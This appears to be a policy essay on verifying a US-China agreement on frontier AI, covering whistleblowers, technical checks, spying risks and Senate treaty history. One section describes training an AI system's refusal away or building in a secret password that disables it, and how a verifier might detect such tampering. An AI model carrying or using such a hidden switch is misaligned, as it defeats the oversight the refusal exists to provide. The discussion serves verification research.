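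Scher and colleagues see part of the problem. They mention financial compensation as an optional addition, but warn that others may see it as paying citizens to turn against their own countries. Baker and colleagues hope governments would regard a formal programme as legitimate because, unlike espionage, it would rest on mutual consent and narrow rules. That is plausible when the report is about a company that has deceived Beijing, but much less so when it is about a project the Chinese leadership has ordered, because the programme would then invite citizens to expose their own leaders to a rival power.

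The US government would have similar worries. It would have to let Chinese officials meet American engineers in private, even though a jury recently convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for China. It would also need exceptions to its secrecy laws. Harack and colleagues think states would never agree to thorough interviews about work central to their security, because a witness might reveal too much by accident. A whistleblower who moved to the other country could reveal every important secret she knew.

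### Interviews, auditors and job records

Other provisions in the draft depend less on an employee's courage. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on related ones. The researcher's home state could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but in practice this would allow official minders like those who made the Iraqi interviews so hard to interpret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends neutral locations and guarantees of safety instead. Baker and colleagues note that more reliable lie detectors would strengthen interviews, but they do not recommend developing them because they could be abused.

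The two governments could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories that now do other work. Unlike a local whistleblower, a foreign auditor betrays nobody by reporting, and his family lives beyond the host state's reach. But he can watch only the organisations that both governments know about and have agreed to include.

The most promising of these provisions may be the draft's monitoring of where researchers with relevant skills work, which would not require anyone to inform on others. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff worldwide, and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. The contributor lists for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 contain 544 names in total. If 50 of those people left for jobs that nobody could describe, the United States would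 have good reason to ask where they had gone. China could give them false jobs, much as the Soviet Union hid weapons work behind a civilian organisation, but colleagues and foreign collaborators might notice that they had stopped publishing. It could also use unknown researchers, who would probably make slower progress.

The draft is weak on following up leads from these sources. A challenge inspection, in which one state demands to see a suspected site in another, requires consensus on the Executive Council. While the United States and China are the only members, either can block an inspection of its own territory. *Article X*, a web version of the same provisions, requires only a majority, which would help if the council had more members. In both versions, the host must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during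 that time, but this would not stop someone inside from deleting files.

### Loyal teams and empty chairs

Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. They doubt that rewards and legal protection would overcome a major effort by the Prover to compartmentalise the work and keep its staff loyal. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic, expecting whistleblower systems to help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects.

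*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, citing strong precedent. But familiar precedents, such as the American securities programme, protect people who report a company to their own government, which is little help if that government ordered the violation. The doubts of Harack and colleagues are therefore more convincing for government-ordered violations, which rivals fear most.

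Their view also suggests that these programmes would be most effective where insiders already talk. Suppose a programme multiplied the Chinese reporting rate by ten, to 0.1% per person per year, and had no effect in the United States. With 300 insiders on each side, the chance of discovering a Chinese violation would rise from 3% to 26%. The detection gap would still be about 69 percentage points.

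A programme could be useful even if nobody reported anything. A cheating state would have to exclude its well-known researchers from the secret project or trust each of them to lie to foreign officials several times a year. Relying on a small team of vetted people would slow the work, giving satellites, spies and accountants more time to find the violation. The programme might also catch companies that broke the rules without Beijing's approval. The Chinese government would then have less reason to intimidate the witness and might welcome the information.

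To the objection that a closed state could keep its staff at home, Baker and colleagues reply that inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding something. But the Iraqi interviews showed that refusal is weak evidence of wrongdoing when the innocent often refuse too. A compliant state might keep its staff at home to protect its model designs or to shield its engineers from foreign recruiters.

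It would be better to make attendance itself a duty, as Baker and colleagues also suggest. A state that failed to send its employees would then be in breach of the procedure, whatever its motives. The agreement could attach a fixed penalty, such as switching off a declared data centre until the visits resumed. This would deter open obstruction, but a state determined to cheat would send all its employees on time and coach them on what to say.

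### When AI systems do the research

All these schemes rely on many people having to keep the same secret. AI systems already write most of the code at leading laboratories, and as they take over more of the research, a forbidden project will need fewer human engineers. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers, overseers of AI systems, and workers who build and maintain data centres. But the managers may have ordered the violation, and a maintenance worker can rarely tell what the chips are computing. Automation could therefore reduce both the number of insiders and the average insider's chance of reporting.

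If only ten people on each side knew of a violation and the illustrative rates stayed the same, the chance of discovery within a year would be about 10% in the open state and 0.1% in the closed one. The detection gap would shrink from 92 percentage points to 9. As with a move to classified work, China would lose most of the reassurance it now gets from American openness.

Baker and colleagues tentatively propose AI whistleblowers to replace the missing human ones. An agreement could require developers to train AI engineering systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove this behaviour, but the people it would need to do so could report the removal.

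*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examines an idea related to whistleblower programmes, in which AI systems refuse to help break international agreements. A developer could train the refusal away or build in a secret password that switches it off. To catch this, the Verifier would probably have to re-run parts of the training and confirm that the model in use was the one it had checked. The rules of an agreement may also change, so the behaviour would have to be easy to update but hard to tamper with. The paper estimates the time needed at one to 100 years, and marks the estimate with a question mark.

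Reporting by AI systems raises problems that refusal does not. A thousand copies of one model are closer to a single insider than to a thousand engineers who can each decide separately, because one change to the model could stop them all from reporting. AI systems would also raise false alarms. If they carried out a million tasks a year and mistook a lawful task for a violation once in every 100,000 tasks, they would file ten false reports a year. The systems would also need a communication line out of the data centre that the Prover could not cut, and few governments would let software inside their most sensitive laboratories contact a rival on its own initiative.

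A rule that only required AI systems to refuse to help with cheating would be easier to accept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that states might still object to a model that did not put national interests first. But the rule would not require a connection to a foreign government, and a state that wanted to use AI labour to cheat would first have to find engineers willing to remove the refusal.

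## Whether technical verification can close the gap

Even if a whistleblower programme made Chinese insiders ten times as likely to report, most of the detection gap would remain. Technical verification might do better, because a power meter's readings don't depend on whether a country has a free press. If devices caught violations equally well on both sides, it would matter much less that Chinese engineers are far less likely than American engineers to report them.

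Suppose a company declares a single training run that used 500 H100 chips for two months. At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run comes to roughly 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. In the framework of Baker and colleagues, the Verifier has to find out whether the company did the training it declared, whether that training was within the rules, whether the rest of the data centre did anything undeclared, and whether the state has data centres it never declared. Most of the devices under development address only the first three questions.

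### Four ways to check a training run

The most direct method relies on the chips. Many already have some form of secure boot, which makes a chip start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues suggest that this software could sign a certificate for every job, recording the code and data used and the model produced. A related feature, confidential computing, runs an agreed program on encrypted data without showing the data to anyone. With it, the Verifier could test the finished model and learn only whether it passed.

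OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated this with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, with each party keeping its data hidden from the others. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks that companies could use the approach at scale today for work of low or medium sensitivity. Using it between rival governments would be harder. The industry designed confidential computing for commercial customers, and Harack warns against relying on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Researchers with small budgets have defeated the protections of leading companies. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost $120 billion. Current versions of confidential computing also struggle with the largest models, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting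 of over 100 researchers and engineers.

Network taps avoid the need to trust the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a data centre's computers and the outside world. The taps turn the traffic into cryptographic hashes. The Verifier receives only the hashes, and the company keeps the data. Months later, the Verifier can pick a hash and require the company to produce the matching data inside a secured facility. The outgoing hashes pass through an optical splitter, a passive component that gives the company an identical copy, so the company can confirm that nothing else is leaving. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built.

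Taps at the boundary make it hard to get the results of a secret job out of the building, but they do not stop a company from running one. The design also assumes that most traffic comes from a finished model answering customers, whereas training involves heavy traffic between the chips. Taps on those internal links could reveal much more about a training run, but Baker and colleagues expect that the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. The boundary device should be cheaper. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

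Power meters and other analog sensors, which can also record heat or electromagnetic emissions, reveal much less. If the company declares that 500 chips were training and the rest were idle, but the building drew enough power for 1,000 busy chips, then the declaration leaves out some work. Sensors appeal to governments worried about secrets because the readings don't reveal the model's design. Power readings are imprecise, however. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of estimating computation from power to within 10%. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 10% error equals 10,000 chips, which could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Random errors would partly cancel out over many chips and weeks, but a consistent bias would not.

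Sensors cannot confirm that the declared training took place, so Baker and colleagues pair them with partial re-running. The company saves copies of the model at intervals, and the Verifier repeats the training for a random sample of the stretches between copies. The formula for insiders also applies here. If 1% of the stretches are false and the Verifier repeats 300 of them, it has a 95% chance of hitting at least one false stretch. The Verifier can raise the number it repeats to 3,000, but it has no such control over how many Chinese engineers will talk.

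Repeating a computation exactly is hard because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. Auditors have had to accept approximate matches, which leave some room for cheating. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that software can predict the rounding and reproduce a model's answers bit for bit, even without the same type of chip. The result applies to finished models answering prompts. The organisers of the May workshop still listed evidence about training as a direction for future research, and Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest company might fabricate records of training it never did. Tests for detecting such records are incomplete.

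The company will not want a rival to repeat its training on the rival's own computers, since that would mean handing over the model and code. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. In a similar arrangement from Baker and colleagues, the Verifier supplies and guards the computers, so it knows that the tests run properly, while the Prover controls the outer room and everything that leaves it. The company brings in its files, whose hashes must match those recorded during the original run. The computers repeat part of the work, check it against the rules and release a verdict. The arrangement also protects the Verifier's secrets. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a company that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass.

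Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about a computation without revealing its inputs, might one day make such a building unnecessary. Producing the proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the computation itself, though *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers have been narrowing this difference for two years.

### How far the pilots have got

None of this is ready to verify compliance with a treaty. Lucid Computing, a startup, is fitting its equipment to two servers with a total of 16 H100s at a research institute with government funding. The equipment is meant to show where the chips are, what they are doing and which model is loaded. The institute's team will attack it using a plan that Lucid does not see beforehand, and the results will be published even if they are embarrassing. The project lasts 18 months and has so far announced targets but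 no findings. Lucid calls the system "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

A second pilot comes from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, whose *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes network taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. Amodo also grades the whole field's progress. According to Lucid's summary of the grades, the algorithms have advanced well, but physical security, the safe installation of taps and the security of the computers that would do the re-running are all "not on track", and nobody has begun adversarial testing of the re-running method.

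Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on one family of devices that attach to AI chips, and another $2 million to $10 million that funders announced in 2025 for such hardware more broadly. A lack of money is easier to fix than a physical barrier, and two governments that wanted an agreement could spend far more. But the remaining work is mostly engineering and hostile testing, which take time even with a large budget.

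### The gap when devices work equally well

Suppose that technical checks catch a violation with probability t on both sides, and that they do so independently of insiders. If insiders would reveal the open state's violation with probability a and the closed state's with probability b, the chances of discovery are

open state: 1 − (1 − a)(1 − t)

closed state: 1 − (1 − b)(1 − t)

Subtracting the second from the first gives a detection gap of (a − b)(1 − t), so the technical checks multiply the original gap by 1 − t. If insiders expose 95% of violations in one state and 3% in the other, checks that catch half of all violations cut the gap from 92 percentage points to 46, and checks that catch 90% cut it to about 9.

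The assumption that the two methods are independent is doubtful. A state that organises its cheating well may both defeat the devices and silence the staff, while a suspicious reading may encourage an engineer to speak. But dependence makes little difference here. If t is 90%, the closed state's chance of discovery must lie between 90% and 93% however the methods interact, because its insiders add so little. The open state's must lie between 95% and 100%, so the gap is between 2 and 10 points.

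Better verification strengthens deterrence faster than it narrows the gap. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from June 2026, uses a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. At a 3% chance of discovery, a closed state's loss would have to be about 33 times the gain. At 51.5%, the chance when t is 50%, it would have to be only about twice the gain. Even mediocre devices could therefore make cheating not worthwhile for China while leaving the United States considerably more exposed than China.

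That is less reassuring if a state thinks a secret run would win it a lasting lead, since the gain would far exceed any penalty. Timing also matters, because if the Verifier repeats the work six months after a two-month run, the company will have had the model for half a year.

The Verifier also cannot push t close to 100% just by taking more samples. The working draft points out that a state could secretly rehearse its attacks on copies of the equipment. If there is a 20% chance that the Prover has found a flaw that defeats every device of the same design, t cannot exceed 80%, however many samples the Verifier takes. Checks are not independent if one flaw can defeat them all, and a workforce in which nobody would ever talk presents a similar problem. The draft proposes combining several kinds of equipment from different suppliers, which are less likely to share a flaw.

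### The gap when they do not

A closed state may find it easier to hide data centres, chips or power use. In the United States, a large data centre normally needs planning permission and a grid connection, and local residents may publicly oppose it. A Chinese ministry could build one on a military site, have a state power company omit the site from its records, and fill it with domestic chips that no foreign supplier had recorded. Satellite images might still show the building, but not what was inside it.

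| Technical detection (open state / closed state) | Open state's violation found | Closed state's violation found | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 3% | 92 points |
| 50% / 50% | 97.5% | 51.5% | 46 points |
| 90% / 90% | 99.5% | 90.3% | 9 points |
| 90% / 50% | 99.5% | 51.5% | 48 points |
| 90% / 30% | 99.5% | 32.1% | 67 points |

The gap depends almost entirely on how well the checks work in the closed state. Raising t from zero to 90% adds less than 5 percentage points to the open state's already high chance of discovery, but 87 to the closed state's. An American negotiator should therefore care much more about inspectors' access to Chinese data centres than about sparing American ones from inspection.

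This changes if the American work is classified. Insiders might then have only a 10% chance of revealing an American violation and a 3% chance of revealing a Chinese one, a gap of 7 points. If the devices catch 90% of American violations but 50% of Chinese ones, the chances of detection rise to 91% and 51.5%, so technical verification would widen the gap to about 40 points.

The low figures for the closed state are more plausible than they may look, because a cheater can choose how to cheat. Baker and colleagues observe that a rational Prover will pick the route least likely to be detected, so the system is about as good as its weakest part. If devices would catch 90% of violations in declared data centres but a hidden data centre has only a 30% chance of being discovered, the Prover will build a hidden one, and the relevant t is 30% however good the taps are.

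China would have its own reasons to worry. American companies own many more AI chips, so the same percentage error in an inventory could hide far more computing power in the United States. An agreement might therefore need to allow a smaller percentage error for the country with more chips.

### Hidden sites, small experiments and tampering

To find a hidden data centre, the Verifier needs to account for chips rather than monitor their computations. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. If a state had diverted 2% of the chips on a register, checking 150 at random would reveal at least one missing chip with a probability of about 95%. Sampling would not detect chips that were never registered, such as those stockpiled before the agreement or made in an undeclared factory. The Verifier would have to find those using satellites,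 suppliers' documents, spies and insiders. Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working without a regularly renewed licence, which would make a hidden cluster useless. But whoever controlled the licences could switch off a rival's computers, so neither side is likely to accept this without strong safeguards.

Training large models across many small data centres would make the search harder. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to do this with little loss of efficiency, in which case the Verifier would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

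Algorithmic research is harder to verify by technical means. Many useful experiments would fit on the few chips that the strict draft exempts from monitoring, where no tap or power meter would record them. For limits on research, technical verification therefore leaves the gap created by insider reporting roughly unchanged.

Tampering falls between these cases. The devices are supposed to reveal it, and the skilled people it requires might also report it. A specialist in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip design, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. In an open state this is a strong safeguard. In a closed state those employees are as reluctant to talk as anyone else. If 100 of them knew, each with a 0.01% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of a report within a year would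 be about 1%.

For this reason, the people who guard the equipment may matter more than the people who work with it. The June working draft assumes that the two sides will continuously monitor the cabling, the perimeter and everyone entering or leaving, and that inspectors will examine random hardware samples. Like the foreign auditors in the strict draft, these inspectors would betray nobody by reporting a broken seal. Technical verification still relies on people, but it can rely more on the Verifier's own people, if the Prover lets them in, and less on frightened locals.

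Technical verification will also produce some false alarms. A mismatch could mean cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory. If the Verifier checked 10,000 samples a day and one in a million failed for innocent reasons, it would record three or four such failures a year. These would at least occur on both sides, unlike mistaken allegations from insiders, most of which would come from the open state. The working draft proposes that the parties agree in advance on steps for investigating each failure until they can attribute it to error or malice.

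### When better monitoring means better spying

Even if such equipment works, states may not allow it into their data centres. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that shows a state is complying also shows its rival where it is vulnerable. An inspection regime must reveal enough to satisfy the Verifier but no more than the Prover can safely disclose. If no regime can do both, agreement is impossible, even when both states would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race.

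In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this argument to AI. Missile silos are large, fixed and good for little else, so a satellite can count them without exposing much. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector may have to learn a company's secrets to find out which. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are conspicuous, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. A monitor checking that a training run stayed below a limit may also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

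Better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach. It is meant to ease the trade-off by letting the Verifier see more while intruding less, but Daley argues that it also makes for better spying. A series of bland compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and, combined with satellite images and hiring and supply records, when its next model is due. The Prover also has to consider what a rival could extract from stored data with the AI systems available in five years. It will therefore restrict what it hands over, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

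The inferences that Daley describes would probably expose the United States more than China. Chinese analysts could combine the compliance data with American job advertisements, company accounts, research papers and leaks to the press. American analysts would have less such material to combine with China's data. Even if both countries used the same devices, the United States could therefore incidentally reveal more, for the same reason that it does with insider reporting.

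How serious this is depends on the design. A check that returns only pass or fail reveals at most one bit of information, so 1,000 such checks a year reveal at most 125 bytes, about the length of a short text message and too little to reconstruct a model. A design that combined hashes with a jointly trusted data centre would therefore leak far less than an engineer describing a training run to an inspector. But this limit applies only to the pass-or-fail results. The register of chips, the volume of traffic and any power readings would disclose more, and Daley worries about these kinds of data.

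Daley proposes a requirement called filterability. The equipment should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to confirm what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Daley concedes that nobody has shown this to be possible against a hostile state, and expects it only to slow the spiral of suspicion. The taps designed by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues are an attempt at filterability, since the company can see every hash that leaves. They should be properly tested before anyone concludes that the spiral is unavoidable.

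Better instruments would not settle how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that no seismologist had calculated either number. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

### What researchers in both countries will discuss

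On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, European and Chinese authors. The paper examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that the other country could check. It presents three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, as complementary. It also considers how the two countries could develop verification methods together, so that each would trust the result.

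Shih and colleagues say that finding a scheme both governments would accept will take more research, testing and consultation with officials and industry, and that some methods are more mature than others. The paper is valuable partly because of who wrote it. If a purely American team designed the devices, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect hidden functions. Joint development would let specialists from both countries look for such functions from the start.

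Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also shows Chinese interest in the technical route. It argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. A Chinese official could endorse this much more easily than a programme that invites Chinese engineers to report their own leaders to Washington. However, a scholar's article is weak evidence of what the leadership would sign. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that binding, enforceable agreements are probably not possible right now, and recommends that the two countries work on safety in parallel instead.

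### How much weight the devices must carry

Technical checks can supplement insiders rather than replace them. Removing insiders would close the detection gap only by making American violations harder to find. It would also weaken the verification devices, because staff are among those most likely to notice tampering. The United States needs technical checks that work well enough in China that it no longer depends on Chinese insiders. If the checks work equally well in both countries, they have to catch about 89% of violations to bring the gap below 10 percentage points. A government that cares more about deterrence than about symmetry could accept a lower detection rate.

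For large training runs in declared data centres, that level looks achievable within several years if governments pay for the work and allow inspectors in. Whistleblowers would then be a useful supplement. For hidden data centres, reaching it depends on how well states can track chips and on their intelligence services. For small-scale research, no technical method looks likely to replace insiders soon, so an agreement that bans such research will keep relying on them and will remain lopsided. Negotiators who want to limit the imbalance could confine the binding rules to large-scale computing, but those rules would not restrict algorithmic progress.

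Governments may not have several years to wait for better verification devices. An agreement signed in 2027 would at first have to rely on satellites, spies, inspectors who count chips and monitor entrances, and whatever employees are willing to say. The United States would be most exposed during this period, and would have to decide whether to sign based on the promise of devices that had not yet withstood a serious attack.

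## How the US Senate judged treaties with closed states

An AI agreement signed as a treaty would need the US Senate's consent. The Senate has decided several times whether to accept limits that a closed state might secretly break, and each time opponents have warned that the United States would comply while its rivals cheated. It approved a missile treaty with the Soviet Union in 1988 and a ban on chemical weapons in 1997, but rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999. An earlier attempt to ban all nuclear tests never reached a vote, partly because Soviet leaders thought inspections would expose their own country.

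### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s scientists could detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere from far away, but they could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 visits a year in 1960 and the Soviet Union proposed three. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in 1961 but later returned to two or three. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven.

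Burr and Montford (2003) explain in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. That implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors had picked sites at random, seven visits would have given them a 7% chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and three visits a 3% chance. If there had been ten secret tests, the chance of reaching at least one would have been 53% with seven visits and 27% with three. Real inspectors would have done better, because they would have chosen the most suspicious tremors.

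The American case for many inspections also rested partly on an estimate by Air Force analysts that greatly overstated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet negotiators rightly challenged the estimate, but the work was so highly classified that American scientists took several years to find the error.

The two governments disagreed about what they had already offered each other. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, believed that an American negotiator had mentioned two to four inspections. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the negotiator had said eight to ten. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, a Soviet official later told the American editor Norman Cousins that Khrushchev had thought three would satisfy Washington, and that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked"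 when Kennedy refused.

About 73% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, two remote areas with few military secrets. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, therefore proposed in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* accepting Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two for the Kuriles alone. He estimated that this would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections anywhere. Each side could also save up unused visits over five years, allowing up to seven in a single year.

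By July Khrushchev would not accept even one inspection. When the American envoy Averell Harriman assured him that the United States did not intend to spy, Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping a man in the room to watch the cat. Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head, according to Harriman in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*.

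Khrushchev had reason to be suspicious of inspections. President Dwight Eisenhower had valued them partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and in 1960 the Soviets had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. But Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he was also hiding weakness, because inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This fear of collateral disclosure was unrelated to cheating on a test ban.

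Insiders are more likely to expose an open state's violations, but a foreign inspector may learn more in a closed state, because less about it is already public. A Soviet inspector in Nevada could have read much of the background in American newspapers before he arrived.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor by national technical means. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, supported the ban on condition that underground testing continued and monitoring improved. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

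### What the Senate requires

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. If all 100 attend, 34 can block it. The Senate can also attach conditions, which the Heritage Foundation's *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty* describes as what the Senate requires in return for its consent. Some conditions only require the President to report to Congress or certify something. Others would change the treaty so much that the other side would have to renegotiate, and senators who want to defeat a treaty without voting against it often propose these.

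No treaty can guarantee that every violation comes to light, so American officials developed a standard called effective verification. At the hearings on the 1988 missile treaty, the veteran arms negotiator Paul Nitze defined it as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* notes that in 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added a second test, which was that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate danger.

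For the United States, effective verification depends on how well it can detect the other side's violations, and does not require both sides to detect equally well. Suppose the United States would discover 90% of significant Soviet violations in time, while Moscow would discover 99% of American ones. The United States may be safe enough despite the gap of 9 percentage points. If each side would discover only 20%, the treaty would fail the standard even though there is no gap. The standard leaves out some harms of openness, such as false accusations and collateral disclosure. Baker's second test is also harder to meet against a closed state, because small violations are the easiest to hide.

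Timing matters as much as the chance of detection. Suppose a hidden missile force would take five years to become dangerous and the United States would need two years to respond. If the chance of discovery is 50% in each year, the chance of discovering the force in the three years available is 88%. Now suppose a forbidden AI model would become dangerous after six months and a response would take four months. With the same monitoring, the chance of discovering the model in the two months available is only about 11%. Daley writes that a system gives no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model.

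### Missiles in 1988

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Carnegie Endowment notes that it was the first American treaty to allow US inspectors on Soviet soil. They could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year to designated sites. Americans would also live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and a Soviet team would do the same in Utah. The Votkinsk factory also made a permitted missile, the SS-25, that closely resembled the banned SS-20, so the Soviet Union agreed to open its SS-25 shelters for American satellites to photograph.

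Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina, led the opposition. *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin* reports that he called the treaty "an engraved invitation to cheat" and gave the secretary of state a classified document that he said showed Moscow had misled the United States about the number of its missiles. Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union could hide some missiles in its vast territory. But he argued, in testimony quoted in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, that a secret force large enough to matter would be costly and risky, and that Soviet commanders would trust it less every year without flight tests. That argument would be weaker for AI, because a developer can test a forbidden model without leaving the data centre.

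Opponents tried to delay the treaty until the Soviet Union had proved its honesty. Steve Symms of Idaho proposed waiting until the President certified that Moscow was obeying the bans on biological and chemical warfare. The Senate set the proposal aside by 86 votes to 11, according to Voteview (1988). Symms's suspicion was correct, because the Soviet biological weapons programme was then at full strength, though its first defector would not leave for more than a year. Three days after that vote, the Senate also set aside, by 81 to 13, Helms's demand that the President first certify Soviet figures on the SS-20. Most senators evidently thought a treaty with inspections was worth making even with a state that might cheat on treaties without them.

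The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, but only after examining the text for five months and finding flaws that the administration had missed. Secretary of State George Shultz had to return to Geneva to settle them with his Soviet counterpart. The most disputed condition barred presidents from changing the agreed interpretation of the treaty without the Senate's approval. Democrats feared that Reagan would reinterpret the treaty later, as he had tried to do with the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Pete Wilson, a California Republican, objected to the imbalance and proposed that no interpretation should bind the United States unless it equally bound the Soviet Union, as the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* reports. The difference was real, because no Soviet legislature could have restricted Gorbachev in the same way.

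Moscow mostly complied with the INF Treaty. It destroyed 1,846 missiles, and Hafemeister judges that the six violations the US government listed were militarily insignificant. In a seventh, more embarrassing case, the Soviet Union had not declared 72 SS-23 missiles in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The United States learned of them only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was scrapping its own. American officials concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith. The inspectors had missed the missiles, which became known because East Germany, until then a closed state, was opening up.

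Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided (*The Foreign Service Journal*, 2020), and a much more serious violation came later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States accused Russia from 2013 of developing a forbidden cruise missile, and Russia denied the accusation but later deployed the missile. American intelligence had detected the violation, but six years of protests did not reverse it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

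### Chemical weapons in 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention put many more countries under inspection, and private companies as well. International inspectors would routinely visit declared chemical plants, and any member could demand a challenge inspection of a site it suspected. The treaty would affect about 2,000 industrial facilities in the United States.

Opponents argued bluntly that compliance would be unequal. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Defeat the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) warned that the treaty would disarm the United States while Iran, Syria, North Korea and Libya stayed out. James Woolsey, then CIA director, had told senators in 1994 that he could not claim high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones.

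Supporters replied that staying out would not stop anyone else from cheating. Colin Powell, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that rejecting the treaty because of rogue states would be like refusing to join NATO because Russia was not a member. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat from New York, argued that unequal compliance was a reason to join. He quoted a lawyer's remark that the United States could not "match the Russians in deviousness or the Libyans in irresponsibility", and concluded that it had the most to gain from enforceable rules. Both arguments appear in the Congressional Record (1997). The more practical answer was that Congress had already ordered the destruction of the American stockpile in 1985, so the United States was giving up its chemical weapons with or without the treaty.

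Inspections of American companies raised a different worry. In a list of objections in the Congressional Record, an opponent called them expensive, a threat to security and "quite possibly unconstitutional", because the Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches. The opponent also feared other treaty members could use shared information to advance their own weapons programmes. But the companies facing inspection mostly supported the treaty. The chief executives of 53 chemical firms warned that staying out could damage their standing as suppliers, and many in the industry estimated that it could lose $600 million a year in exports.

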